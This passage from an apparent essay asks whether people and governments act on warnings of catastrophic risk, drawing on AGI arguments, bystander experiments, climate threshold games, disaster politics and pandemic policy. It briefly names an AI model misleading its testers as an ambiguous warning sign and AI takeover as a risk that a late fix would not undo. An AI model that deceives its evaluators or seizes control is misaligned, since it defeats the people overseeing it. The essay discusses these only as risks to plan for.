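In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then pumped smoke in through a vent in the wall. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of the eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

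Somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three people, or 38%, compared with 75% of people who were alone in the room. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting it and paid no attention to one another, at least one of them would report it 98% of the time.

Yudkowsky begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which groups of students often failed to report smoke filling the room. He thinks each student felt uneasy but didn't want to look panicky, and so tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A fire alarm ends it because everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, which makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. The alarm has this effect even though most alarms are false, so that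 an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.

He argues that there will never be such an alarm for AGI, partly because even the inventors of a technology often can't tell how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he supervised the first one. People can also explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess takes less general intelligence than many had assumed.

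Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. He concluded that such people sound calm because the audience expects it, not because they have a model of how AI will progress.

One sign on his list was an AI that seemed clever in conversation. He wrote that leading researchers would believe AGI was near when they saw one, by which time he thought it would already be AGI. Chatbots now seem clever to most people who use them, and researchers still disagree about how near AGI is, much as he predicted. But the public alarm over AI in 2023 and 2026 (covered in a later section) suggests that people can stop being embarrassed about a danger without agreeing on when it will come.

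### What real fire alarms do

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes this account. She accepts that people hold back when others are watching, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or would need one to act.

People often don't leave when a real alarm rings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, participants sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. This evidence is anecdotal, and the psychologist behind the first film never wrote up the results, but it does show that people can hear an alarm without taking it as permission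 to leave.

Grace thinks alarms mostly help in simpler ways. They wake people who are asleep, give nervous people a reason they can cite for leaving besides their own judgement, and make a noise unpleasant enough to drive out people who aren't worried. In a school or dormitory, people leave because someone in authority will be angry if they break the rule to leave. Whoever wrote that rule did so long before any fire, when being cautious didn't make them look frightened.

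If she is right, the lack of an alarm for AI is partly a choice. People built fire alarms and agreed in advance what to do when one rings. A government or company could likewise pick a measurable sign of danger and commit to a response before anyone has to look scared. Responsible scaling policies are roughly an attempt to do this. Somebody still needs the power to enforce the commitment, as university police do when they make students leave a dormitory.

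Grace expects people to respond in small steps when there is no alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says "maybe", and a third gets up to look. Each person who shows concern makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so. Her example is the history of recombinant DNA. A few scientists worried about certain experiments and others opposed those few to the end, but the field still met to discuss precautions. She admits that this process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

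Action that spreads from person to person can also stop early. Suppose ten people in a smoky room differ in how many others must leave before they will. The first leaves regardless, the second leaves once one person has gone, the third once two have, and so on, until the room is empty. If the second person instead needs two people to go first, the first person leaves alone and the other nine stay. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave so differently. If large institutions work the same way, knowing how worried the average official is may not be enough to forecast what officials will do together.

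### Embarrassment, and the people who do help

Participants who hadn't reported the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They also claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room. Although they didn't blame embarrassment, their accounts don't rule it out, because people may not know why they sat still or may not want to admit it.

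Another experiment by the same psychologists is harder to reconcile with it. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), participants sat in separate rooms and overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Each believed either that nobody else could hear it or that one or four others could. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Nobody could see them hesitate, so they had little reason to fear looking foolish. They may have assumed that someone else had already gone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

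A victim isn't necessarily worse off with more witnesses. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of helping and decide separately, there is an 84% chance that at least one will help, almost the same as with a single witness. Being in a group reduced the chance that anyone responded far more in the smoke-filled room experiment, where people could see one another doing nothing.

Grace also asks whether the groups or the individuals were mistaken. Three people who all doubt that smoke means fire have more evidence than one person does, and there was no fire. Experimenters can't put people in real danger, so they can show that groups react less than individuals do, but not which reaction is correct.

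Field studies have found much more helping than laboratory experiments. In 1969 Irving Piliavin and colleagues had men pretend to collapse on the New York subway. Passengers helped on 95% of trips when the man carried a cane, and on half when he smelled of alcohol. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, used security-camera recordings of 219 arguments and assaults in public places in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and more often when more people were around. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with over 7,700 participants in total. They still found that each person is less likely to help when others are present, but the effect was weaker in emergencies that people saw as dangerous.

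The experiments and the field studies are consistent if the presence of other people mainly slows a response when the signs of danger are ambiguous. Smoke from a vent might be steam, but a man lying on the floor of a train is clearly in trouble. An effect limited to ambiguous signs is narrower than the one Yudkowsky claims, but it covers the early stages of most large risks. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, or an AI model that misleads its testers, is ambiguous like the smoke, though an asteroid with a known orbit is more like the man on the train.

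### When everyone knows the danger

Reporting smoke takes only a short walk, but reducing a large risk costs money that everyone would prefer somebody else to spend. Economists study this problem with threshold games, in which the members of a group risk losing their money unless their contributions reach a target. The players don't need a warning, because they already know what the danger is, how likely it is and what would prevent it.

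In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed €120 by the end. If it fell short, the students had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had left, depending on the version of the game. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody got their contribution back.

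A fair share of the €120 target is €20. Suppose a group that misses the target has a 90% risk of losing the money its members kept, and the other five students pay €100 between them. A student who pays the last €20 keeps €20 for certain. One who pays nothing has only a 10% chance of taking home €40, which is worth €4 on average, so it is better to pay. But if the other five pay nothing, one student cannot reach €120 alone. Paying €20 then leaves an average of €2, and paying nothing leaves €4, so it is better not to pay.

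"Everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are therefore both stable, because no student gains by being the only one to change. Everyone ends up with five times as much money when everyone pays, but a group that starts with nobody paying can't easily switch, which is a simple example of an inadequate equilibrium.

| Risk of loss if the group falls short | Each student's result if all pay €20 | Average result if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
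|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row is a fair test of whether groups act in their own interest. At a 10% risk, paying €20 to protect the other €20 is a bad bargain, so the groups that missed the target were right not to aim for it. At 50%, paying and not paying are worth the same on average. Groups therefore gave up nothing, on average, by failing in two of the three versions, so it would be misleading to quote only the last column as evidence that groups fail at least half the time.

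At a 90% risk, half of the groups still failed, falling only slightly short of the target. That is about the worst way to fail, because the students had already paid most of what safety would have cost. They evidently cared about the target, but probably fell short because each student was tempted to pay a little less than a fair share and hope that the others would make up the difference.

Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed might learn to do better if they played again. That is encouraging for managing fisheries and floods, but less so for existential risks, because nobody could try again after an existential catastrophe.

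Milinski's students couldn't discuss what they were doing. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which groups of 3, 7 and 11 people played a similar game. Players overcame their inaction when they had even a very limited way to tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. Governments can communicate far more than that, which is a reason to expect them to do better than the students if they agree on the target.

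### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Groups that face a known danger often can't agree on what to do, because nobody knows how much action is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to twenty poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

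With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In a second version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. In a third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. All ten groups suffered the loss, and only one had bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping it. Another ten groups knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, and all suffered it too.

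When the students didn't know the threshold, they promised more but bought fewer chips. Their average proposal rose from 152 chips to 166, while the average purchase fell from 151 to 77. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

The reason is that an extra chip can be worth much more to its buyer when the threshold is known. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, the next chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment, so buying the chip loses €0.80 on average. The ten students together gain €2 from the same €1 chip, so the group is better off if someone buys it, but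 no member who cares only about money will. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

If everyone stops after the ten cheap chips, the group has 100, and disaster is certain. Each cheap chip then costs the buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05. Self-interested students would therefore buy none, and each would end up with €16, compared with €30 if everyone had bought all twenty chips.

The students in the game failed to cooperate because they did not know how many chips they had to contribute. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect, because the last chip needed still prevented all of it. This is relevant to arguments about AI and pandemics, in which people spend a lot of time on how bad the worst case would be.

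When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Those were two students out of 200. If one person in a hundred breaks such a pledge and nobody has bought extra, a group of ten fails about 10% of the time, but a group of a hundred fails 63% of the time.

### A prediction made in advance

By the same reasoning, when the threshold is uncertain, one more chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds, plus the €0.05 payment. A €1 chip is therefore worth buying only if that range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges narrower and wider than this.

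| Possible thresholds | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Success disappeared between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The students came from the same university and played for the same money, so it is hard to attribute the difference to some being wiser than others. The result supports the claim that failure can be predicted from a stated mechanism, because the theory predicted which groups would succeed as well as which would fail. The samples are small, though, and the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that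 they are probably the same groups.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning partway through a game can help a group reach its target. In the study, 240 people at an Australian university played a game much like Milinski's, in groups of six, with $40 each and ten rounds. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group fell short of the target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed.

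| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Target is $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| Target is between $0 and $240 | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Same, then a warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Same, then a warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised what people paid in the second half of the game. It may also have saved some groups, but each version had only ten groups, so the difference between three and seven groups could easily be luck. Only two of the groups given the precise warning reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although reaching it would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. The vaguer warning made little difference.

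Each warning appeared on the players' screens at the same point in the game, much as a fire alarm sounds throughout a building at once. If a lack of common knowledge were the only obstacle, even the vague warning should have helped a lot. In these games, an alarm seems to work only if it also shows people how much they have to do.

The second row of the table understates how well the groups cooperated. The target could be as high as $240, so the players could guarantee their safety only by paying everything they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group uncertain about the target earns the most on average if it pays about $107. These groups paid $101, about nine times the roughly $11 that self-interest alone would have led them to pay.

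Barrett and Dannenberg's students fell far short of the best result for their group. One likely reason is that they chose only once, while the Australian players could see in every round whether the others were contributing. Another is that in the game with the widest range of possible thresholds, the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk, whereas every dollar reduced it a little in the Australian game. Uncertainty about a threshold therefore makes cooperation harder but not hopeless, and regular checks on what others contribute may partly make up for the lack of certainty.

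### From students to states and companies

Milinski accepts that a climate conference is more complicated than his game, but he told the Max Planck Society in *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* that the game captures the basic interaction. The most obvious difference is the game's small stakes. A student who plays carelessly loses an evening's spending money, which the experimenter provided. Governments have far more to lose and can hire people to work out the best strategy. They also answer to voters, and many of the benefits they would pay for go to foreigners.

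To make the game more like diplomacy, Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, split groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, some of which elected a representative to play for them. Players who consistently paid less than their share did well because fairer players made up most of the shortfall. Voters tended to elect the selfish players. So a group of countries might still reach its target even if each sends a tough negotiator, as long as enough of the others will pay more.

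Officials may also think differently from students. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, researchers asked negotiators for their own estimates before and after showing them a set of temperature forecasts. They repeated the exercise with business students. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports that the negotiators changed their estimates less than the students did. If that is typical, a warning that works on students in a laboratory may have less effect on negotiators.

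The players in most of these games are also equals who can't punish one another, whereas real countries differ in wealth and can restrict trade with a country that cheats. Inequality can make cooperation harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which software forced three players to pay the maximum in the first three rounds and three others to pay nothing. The players who had kept their money went on paying less when they were free to choose. Groups did much better if they could announce pledges partway through, because the richer players pledged to catch up.

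The behaviour of real governments offers a rough check on Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 paper. They noted, correctly, that countries had pledged too little under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord to meet its goal of limiting warming to 2°C, and warned that countries might do even less than they had pledged by 2020. But according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2020*, the G20 countries as a group were on course to do more than they had pledged, though the pledges were modest and some members were going to miss theirs. In the laboratory, most students who didn't know the threshold had bought fewer chips than they promised. Governments may be more careful than the students were about what they promise in public.

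The players in these games are individuals who pay their own costs and receive their own benefits, so none of the games explains why a country neglects a danger it could profitably reduce alone.

In the games, the experimenter also announces the danger, and every player accepts that the €15 loss is real. AI developers disagree about whether a dangerous level of capability exists, and those who believe it does can't say where it is. Their situation looks more like the widest range in Barrett and Dannenberg's table than like the known threshold.

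A student who doesn't pay saves €20 at most, but a company that carries on after its rivals stop may also win their customers. Suppose Milinski's game gave a prize to anyone who paid nothing while the other five paid their share, and that a disaster would take the prize too. At a 90% risk, the prize would have to be more than €160, four times what the student started with, to make not paying worthwhile. At a 50% risk, any prize would be enough. Whether a company holds back would then depend mostly on how likely its managers think a disaster is, and managers who expect to gain a lot by going ahead have a reason to settle on a low estimate.

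## Whether disasters and near misses change policy

Unlike the students in these games, governments usually get another chance, because floods, epidemics and oil spills recur. We can therefore check whether a government that handled one disaster badly did better the next time. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure implies that it usually won't, while Schubert and Barnett expect a visible disaster to bring a serious response. Political scientists have studied the question for decades, mostly using hurricanes and earthquakes, and their answer depends a good deal on the kind of response.

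### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote in each of about 3,100 counties with federal disaster spending there over the previous three years. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood control. They also adjusted for each county's usual voting habits and for national swings toward or away from the president's party.

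Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term, and they ignored large projects as much as small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters simply never heard about the projects.

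They then estimated what preparedness was worth:

1. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage to property and crops in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. The government spent an average of $670 million on preparedness over two cycles, so 1% is $6.7 million.
3. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% is $49.4 million.
4. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.
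5. A levee keeps working after that, although it wears out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Allowing 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, the total is about $15.

The $15 estimate is uncertain, because the 95% margin of error on the 0.105% gives a total return of about $3 to $28. It is also an average, and further projects would probably be less useful than the ones the government chose first. Even $3 would be a good return, yet preparedness spending fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election. The 5 cents includes grants to fire departments that mostly related to terrorism.

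Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters want disaster relief and have little interest in prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had either raised disaster spending, which meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or refused to. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's rating about three times as much as raising spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, produced similar answers to the main questions.

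Survey respondents may say they favor prevention because it sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and supporters probably timed the votes for when they expected to win, but voters who didn't care about prevention would presumably have rejected more of these measures.

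Both sets of findings can be true. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done. Few real voters know what their president has spent on levees, and news outlets rarely report that a levee held. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If so, they have little reason to advertise prevention, and their silence keeps voters from noticing it.

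Distrust is another possible explanation. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which only politicians know their own motives. Fully rational voters in the model re-elect incumbents at very high rates, even though they are certain those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

If ignorance is the main problem, publicity should help, and a little evidence suggests it does. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' share of the vote was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the counties with grants than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra couldn't rule out other causes. The Bush administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle.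 The scheme had apparently helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

### When a disaster leads to a law

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem. An MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his work gives three reasons why these events help people who want change: attention brings criticism of the existing policy, the policy's defenders have little time to prepare a flattering account of what happened, and campaigners find it easier to recruit.

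In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland argues that what happens after an event draws attention depends on the type of event and on how the people who work on the problem are organised. American earthquake policy has a community of scientists and engineers, and a federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane policy had no group as well organised. According to Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses at congressional hearings on hurricanes mainly discussed relief, whether or not the hearing was about a particular storm. At earthquake hearings that weren't about a particular earthquake, witnesses mainly discussed the federal programme.

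The Exxon Valdez oil spill led to a lasting reform. The tanker ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Birkland credits public outrage with ending a fourteen-year dispute over oil spill legislation. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised shipowners' liability for spills, required new tankers to have double hulls and gave owners until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled ones. Congress could act that quickly partly because its members had already debated the issue many times. The double-hull rule easily outlasted the outrage because hulls that had already been built didn't depend on further votes.

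Flood protection in New Orleans needed money every year, and the work fell behind schedule. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in September 1965, the federal government began a larger effort to strengthen the levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005.

Katrina then prompted action in California, where voters in 2006 approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, mostly for Central Valley levees that experts had already called a "ticking time bomb". Even Los Angeles County, which had little to gain directly, voted 67% in favour. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The survey questions differed slightly, and engineers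 had done a lot of repairs in the meantime, so the drop may overstate how quickly people forgot. But a politician who wanted money for levees clearly had a better chance in 2006 than in 2008.

### What governments did after COVID-19

COVID-19 was a far larger shock than any hurricane, and governments did best at the part of the response they could buy, which was vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than eleven months later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. The United States committed more than $10 billion to the effort and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccines had prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

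Preparing for the next pandemic went worse. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion for it in a much larger spending plan. Congress passed a smaller version of the plan in August 2022, without that money. The funding apparently had enough support within the administration to be proposed, but too little among voters to protect it. Malhotra had already argued on the politics site Good Authority that America was poorly prepared largely because politicians get no reward for preparing.

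Congress did approve smaller measures. In December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by mid-2025 the office had almost no staff. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Vaccines of this type had succeeded quickly in 2020 and were first authorised less than five years before the cancellations.

International reform has been slow as well. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it isn't yet in force. They had put off the hardest question, how countries that share samples of a dangerous pathogen will get a share of the resulting vaccines. Many poorer countries waited a long time for doses in 2021 and don't want to hand over samples for nothing. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt an annex on this question, and the agreement takes effect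 only after 60 countries have ratified it. Members set May 2026 as the target for the annex, so even on that schedule nobody could have signed until more than six years after the pandemic began. The United States stopped negotiating in January 2025 and left the organisation a year later.

Changing existing rules took less time. In June 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations, which already bound them to report outbreaks. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States.

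### Rules on gain-of-function research

Soares's argument relies on a narrower failure, the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research after COVID-19. Evans and Muldoon (2021) date the dispute over this research to 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The US government had funded both projects. After an outcry, it introduced a special review, but only for experiments of this kind on H5N1.

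In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, though nobody fell ill. That July, scientists who opposed the riskiest flu experiments publicly called for a halt, and in October the government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This fits Birkland's account well, because the accidents drew attention to a problem that an organised group already had a proposal for.

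| Date | What the US government did | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused funding | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Replaced the pause with case-by-case review | Health department funding for enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| December 2022 | Barred funding by law | Foreign laboratories studying such pathogens in "countries of concern", including China |
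| May 2024 | Announced a broader review policy, to start in May 2025 | Risky research on pathogens with money from any federal agency |
| May 2025 | Stopped or paused funding by executive order | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research, abroad and at home |

The 2017 review set eight conditions, including that the benefits justify the risks and that there be no safer way to answer the same question. But in 2020 members of the government's biosecurity advisory board complained about the review's secrecy. The public didn't know who sat on the review committee or how many projects it had approved.

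The pause had also produced a warning about the kind of accident that some people later blamed for COVID-19. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2022) describes a study from those years that considered a coronavirus leak. The study rated the risk as quite low under American safety rules, but warned that an escaped virus could start outbreaks in other countries unless the local response was very strong. DiEuliis and Giordano wanted the United States to vet risky research abroad more thoroughly before funding it. Ten months after their paper, Congress went further and barred the health department from funding work on such pathogens by laboratories in countries of concern.

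President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. By July the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy, but the office missed the September 2025 deadline.

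### How far this weakens Soares's evidence

Soares gave his verdict rather early, in October 2022. The government's advisory board had started reviewing the rules that February, and its recommendations led to the 2024 policy. Campaigners often allow six to ten years for a major reform. One reader asked Soares at the time whether a restriction within the next year would change his mind about warning shots. Congress passed one within three months, but it did not apply to laboratories in the United States.

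The delay also supports his case. More than five years passed between the start of the pandemic and the order that paused the research domestically. An equally slow response to a warning about AI could easily come too late.

The politics behind the order make it weaker evidence of learning. In July 2021 the Republican senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Evans and Muldoon call the link between this research and COVID-19 "spurious". They consider a natural origin more likely, and point out that a laboratory can leak an unaltered virus. By 2025 restricting the research had become a Republican cause. The administration that paused it also cancelled vaccine projects and left the World Health Organization, which is hard to explain if its officials had mainly learned that pandemics are dangerous.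 Partisanship doesn't explain everything, though, because a Democratic administration issued the 2024 policy after an expert review.

The restrictions are also much narrower than what Soares had in mind, because they cover only research that the American government pays for. A private company or a laboratory in another country can continue the work with other money, and the Pandemic Agreement doesn't ban it either. Since a pandemic can start anywhere, stopping one country's funding removes only part of the risk.

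The 2014 pause is stronger evidence against Soares's argument than anything that happened after he wrote. Officials stopped funding a line of research within months of accidents that had hurt nobody, and Soares doubted governments would do that even after a disaster that killed millions. He could reply that the pause lasted only three years and that a secretive committee replaced it, but the government was still capable of restraint at least once.

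The record weakens his evidence only modestly. It is no longer true that the United States has done almost nothing about this research. But COVID-19 didn't lead to a prompt international ban, and AI would need something closer to such a ban than to a change in one country's grant rules.

### What each view would have predicted

None of the four views came with a dated forecast for pandemic policy after 2020, so the predictions below are reconstructions.

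| View | Likely prediction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions keep failing | Little useful change, even after millions of deaths | Vaccines arrived in record time |
| Incentives decide | Plenty of money for vaccines, little for preparedness, slow bargaining over who shares what | Few people wanted gain-of-function research, but limits on it took years |
| Societies act on visible dangers | A strong response, followed by lasting investment | Preparedness lost support as the danger left the news |
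| A poor response may be enough | A muddled response that still prevents much of the harm | Almost any outcome short of collapse would fit |

Yudkowsky could count the vaccines under his exception for systems that already work, since researchers had studied mRNA and related coronaviruses for years. But in January 2020 it would have been hard to tell that vaccine development was nearly competent and that virus testing, which began badly in the United States, was not. Schubert can more easily explain the lost funding, because his conditions for sleepwalking into disaster included voters who care more about other things. That makes his view more accurate but also less optimistic, since voters nearly always turn to other concerns once an emergency ends.

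Karnofsky's view fits both the vaccines and the muddled response around them, but pandemics are an easy case for it because a vaccine that arrives after a year can still save many people. A fix that arrives after an AI has taken over would save nobody.

The incentive view explains spending best. Healy and Malhotra had published its central claim in 2009, so anyone who read them could have predicted in 2020 that Congress would spend generously during the emergency and lose interest in preparing for the next one. The view explains policy on gain-of-function research less well. Fauci's critics had something to gain from restricting the research in 2025, but nobody has shown what politicians stood to gain from the 2014 pause.

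## What the record of past global risks shows

COVID-19 is only one case, and people who argue about AI often cite others. Optimists mention the ozone layer or the slow spread of nuclear weapons, while pessimists mention climate change or the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons. Each side can find a precedent, so they argue largely about which past cases AI resembles. The table covers seven risks, with asteroids split in two by size because the United States set a separate target for each.

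| Risk | Credible warning | Serious action | Who paid | Who gained most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1987 (13 years) | Chemical makers and their customers | Everyone, including firms with substitutes to sell | About 99% of the listed chemicals gone |
| Smallpox | 1958 | 1967 (9 years) | Infected countries, with help from donors | Infected countries, and rich ones that could stop vaccinating | No natural case since 1977 |
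| Y2K computer fault | 1971 | About 1996 (25 years) | Owners of the computers | The same owners | Few serious failures, at a cost of $300–600 billion |
| Asteroids over 1 km | 1980 | 1998 (18 years) | American taxpayers | Everyone | 90% found by 2010 |
| Asteroids over 140 m | By 2005 | 2021 (16 years) | American taxpayers | Whoever lives where one would land | 44% found by 2025, against a target of 90% by 2020 |
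| Nuclear proliferation | 1945 | 1968 (23 years) | Countries that went without the bomb | Countries that already had it | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | 1972 (47 years) | Countries that gave up their programmes | Everyone, but nuclear powers most | A treaty that the Soviet Union broke |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1997 (18 years) | Fossil fuel producers and users | Poor countries and people not yet born | Emissions up by about two-thirds since 1990 |

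The dates involve some judgement. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, but the date used here is 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences gave an estimate of the warming that still roughly holds. Everyone already knew about smallpox, so its date is that of the first serious proposal to eradicate it. Choosing other dates could make most of the delays ten years longer or shorter.

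### Ozone, smallpox and Y2K

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

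Self-interest helped a great deal. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined in. The United States was therefore like Olson's group member who gains by acting alone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to sell the replacements.

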